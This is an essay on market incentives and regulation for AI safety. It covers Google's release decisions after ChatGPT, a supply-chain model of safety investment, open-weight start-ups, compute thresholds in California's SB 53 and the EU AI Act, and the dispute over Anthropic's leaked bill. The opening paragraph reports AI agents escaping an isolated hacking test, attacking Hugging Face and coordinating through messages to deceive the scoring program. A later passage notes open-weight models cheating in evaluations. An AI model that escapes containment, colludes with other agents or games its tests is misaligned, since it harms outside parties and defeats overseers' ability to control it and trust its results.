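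A low rate in a test also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came out months later, so OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem. Still, OpenAI had the best result in December and also one of the year's most serious known accidents, which happened before any customer was involved.

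### How ChatGPT changed Google's release policy

Google is the best example of an incumbent that became less cautious when a newcomer arrived. It demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of LaMDA's engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a public release. Executives refused, at least once because the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try a restricted version.

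OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported on a meeting at which Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied with almost exactly the franchise value argument. He said Google had more reputation to lose from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

Google's caution did not last. In January 2023 The New York Times described a presentation in which Google promised to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that the manager in charge of AI ethics reviews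 had overruled her team's judgement that Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added risks to her team's list and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited launch.

Investors gave Google mixed signals. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The error hurt nobody, and investors were probably more worried that Google was behind Microsoft, which had just put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Microsoft had also rushed its release. Its chatbot told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and the company quickly limited the length of conversations.

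Google's handling of LaMDA supports the idea that franchise value makes a firm careful while its market is secure and may make it hurry when it isn't. The case isn't a clean test, because Google also had financial reasons to wait. Chatbots cost more to run than ordinary searches and left less room for advertisements. Meta, another established firm, was less cautious. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the public version after three days because its output included made-up facts.

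Since then, Google has published a safety framework but kept up the faster pace. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report on it about three weeks later. It also launched AI Overviews, which sometimes gave dangerous medical advice. Google got a C in the 2026 index, the same grade as OpenAI, and there is little sign that it is now the more careful of the two, even if it once was.

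Google's earlier caution also led Shazeer and De Freitas to leave in 2021 and found Character.AI, which now faces lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. An incumbent that holds back a risky product may delay the harm, or it may only send the people who want to build the product to a start-up with fewer safeguards.

### Who pays for safety along the supply chain

Many deployers rent a model from a developer, so the safety of the product depends on what both firms spend. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. They act in this order:

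1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete, each choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's safety training and k is the agency's, both measured in examples. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β is how quickly more examples reduce them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general examples help an agency less than its own. Each agency adds examples until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches a target:

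T = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the cost of one more example, and A is how much the agency's profit rises when its cost per sale falls. If the developer's training already reaches the target, the agency adds no examples.

Competition makes A larger than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which raises its own profit but not the industry's, because the rivals lose those customers. If five agencies sell fairly similar holidays (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the examples halves the avoidable accident costs, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

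That still may not be enough. In the same example, the target is about 3% below the level that is best for firms and customers together, and even this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. More competitors can also reduce safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so saves less by cutting costs.

In the main version of the model, the developer pays nothing when an accident happens, and it invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer product. But it pays for the safety training before bargaining begins, and the agencies then keep part of the gain. With a flat subscription fee, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, the developer does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains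 alone. If they make up the difference themselves, the final products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. If they rely entirely on the developer, the amount of training it does determines how safe the products are.

These results apply to errors such as rude replies or bad legal advice, which become steadily rarer with more training and drive away the deployer's customers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. If an AI helped a stranger make a weapon, the travel agency that rented it would suffer almost none of the harm, so the results give no reason to expect competition to prevent disasters. Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, which rules out the kind of newcomer that most worries incumbents. Finally, Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, whereas the market-entry model of Jagadeesan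 and colleagues depends on a conflict between safety and usefulness.

### A newcomer that builds on an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run their own copy. Tsoy leaves this case to future work, but the equations suggest that if a start-up downloads the model without paying a fee, the developer would earn nothing by making it safer for the start-up's customers. The developer may still do so to protect its reputation or to sell a paid version. Otherwise, it would leave nearly all the safety training to the start-up.

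A start-up with little money has less reason to do safety work on a model it downloads. In the travel example, if the start-up would bear only a quarter of the accident costs that an incumbent would, it has reason to do only half as much safety work on the same model.

The start-up may also begin with a less reliable product. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, according to Faisal. Further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair or shut down a copy on someone else's computer. But nobody can change the model without the start-up's knowledge, so the start-up's own tests stay valid for longer, and it can train the model on exactly the cases its customers bring. A well-run start-up could make good use of that control. An insurer or regulator should ask for the test results, because the developer's reputation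 is weak evidence of how a copy that the start-up has altered will behave.

### Rules that depend on size

Legislators often write AI rules that apply only to large models or large companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ individual calculations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model of that size and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a start-up with a rich parent company may have to publish one too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that this approach is meant to let companies design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

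A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts most start-ups, because reaching it costs about $140 million if a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. But it can also exempt dangerous models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face.

Capable models can fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic said most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer operations than this, including some that set new records. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. One model above the threshold brings a company under SB 53, but the duty to report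 on each new model doesn't extend to the company's smaller ones. A newcomer that trained only models below the threshold, even capable ones, would not be covered by the law.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining, the first stage of training, does not determine everything a model can do, because later stages teach it skills such as writing code. Tests of what a model can do would be a better basis for a rule, although somebody would have to test models that may turn out to be harmless. Models above a low threshold could be tested, and the results could determine which rules apply to them.

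The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whoever made it. The Act also gives small firms simpler paperwork, priority access to schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision, and lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company or lower for a small one. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000.

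Simpler paperwork for small firms is easy to defend, because a report that takes two people a month is a much bigger burden for a firm of ten than for a firm of ten thousand. Lower fines are harder to defend on safety grounds because they weaken deterrence for firms that may already be unable to pay for the harm they do, though a €15 million fine that bankrupted a start-up would leave less money to compensate its victims. Revenue and staff numbers are also poor guides to danger. A medical chatbot company with thirty employees can have two million users, and a wrong dose is equally harmful whatever the company's size. Relief for small firms makes most sense if it reduces forms and fees but keeps the same testing standard.

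### The charge that leading developers want to exclude rivals

Critics accuse leading developers, especially Anthropic, of promoting safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025 and repeated it in October 2026, when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. The bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By the estimate used earlier, that much training costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise.

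Anthropic replies that the lower threshold might affect it more than most developers. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold would cover more of its models. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, also said that the draft only turned ideas the company had publicly advocated for months into legal language, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

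The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rule can burden a company and still help it if it burdens rivals more. Compliance that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 25% at one with $20 million. Anthropic could sincerely believe in the rule and also profit from it.

Other evidence counts against the idea that the leading companies share a plan to keep rivals out. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, although it would have spared nearly all their smaller competitors. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If large developers mainly wanted to keep rivals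 out, they would probably agree more often on rules like these. Their lobbying looks at least as much like an effort to avoid their own costs.

Safety advocates made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft, that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. Anthropic sells some of the most capable models, so a high bar for blocking them would benefit it directly. This part of the draft therefore fits the suspicion of self-interest at least as well as the low threshold does.

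Legislators can judge the bill without working out Anthropic's motives, by asking what each duty would cost a small developer and how much danger it would remove. If a test is worth requiring but a small firm can't afford it, the government could pay part of the cost. Tsoy finds that subsidies can increase safety training without reducing firms' profits. Subsidising tests would similarly remove much of a large developer's advantage without lowering the standard.
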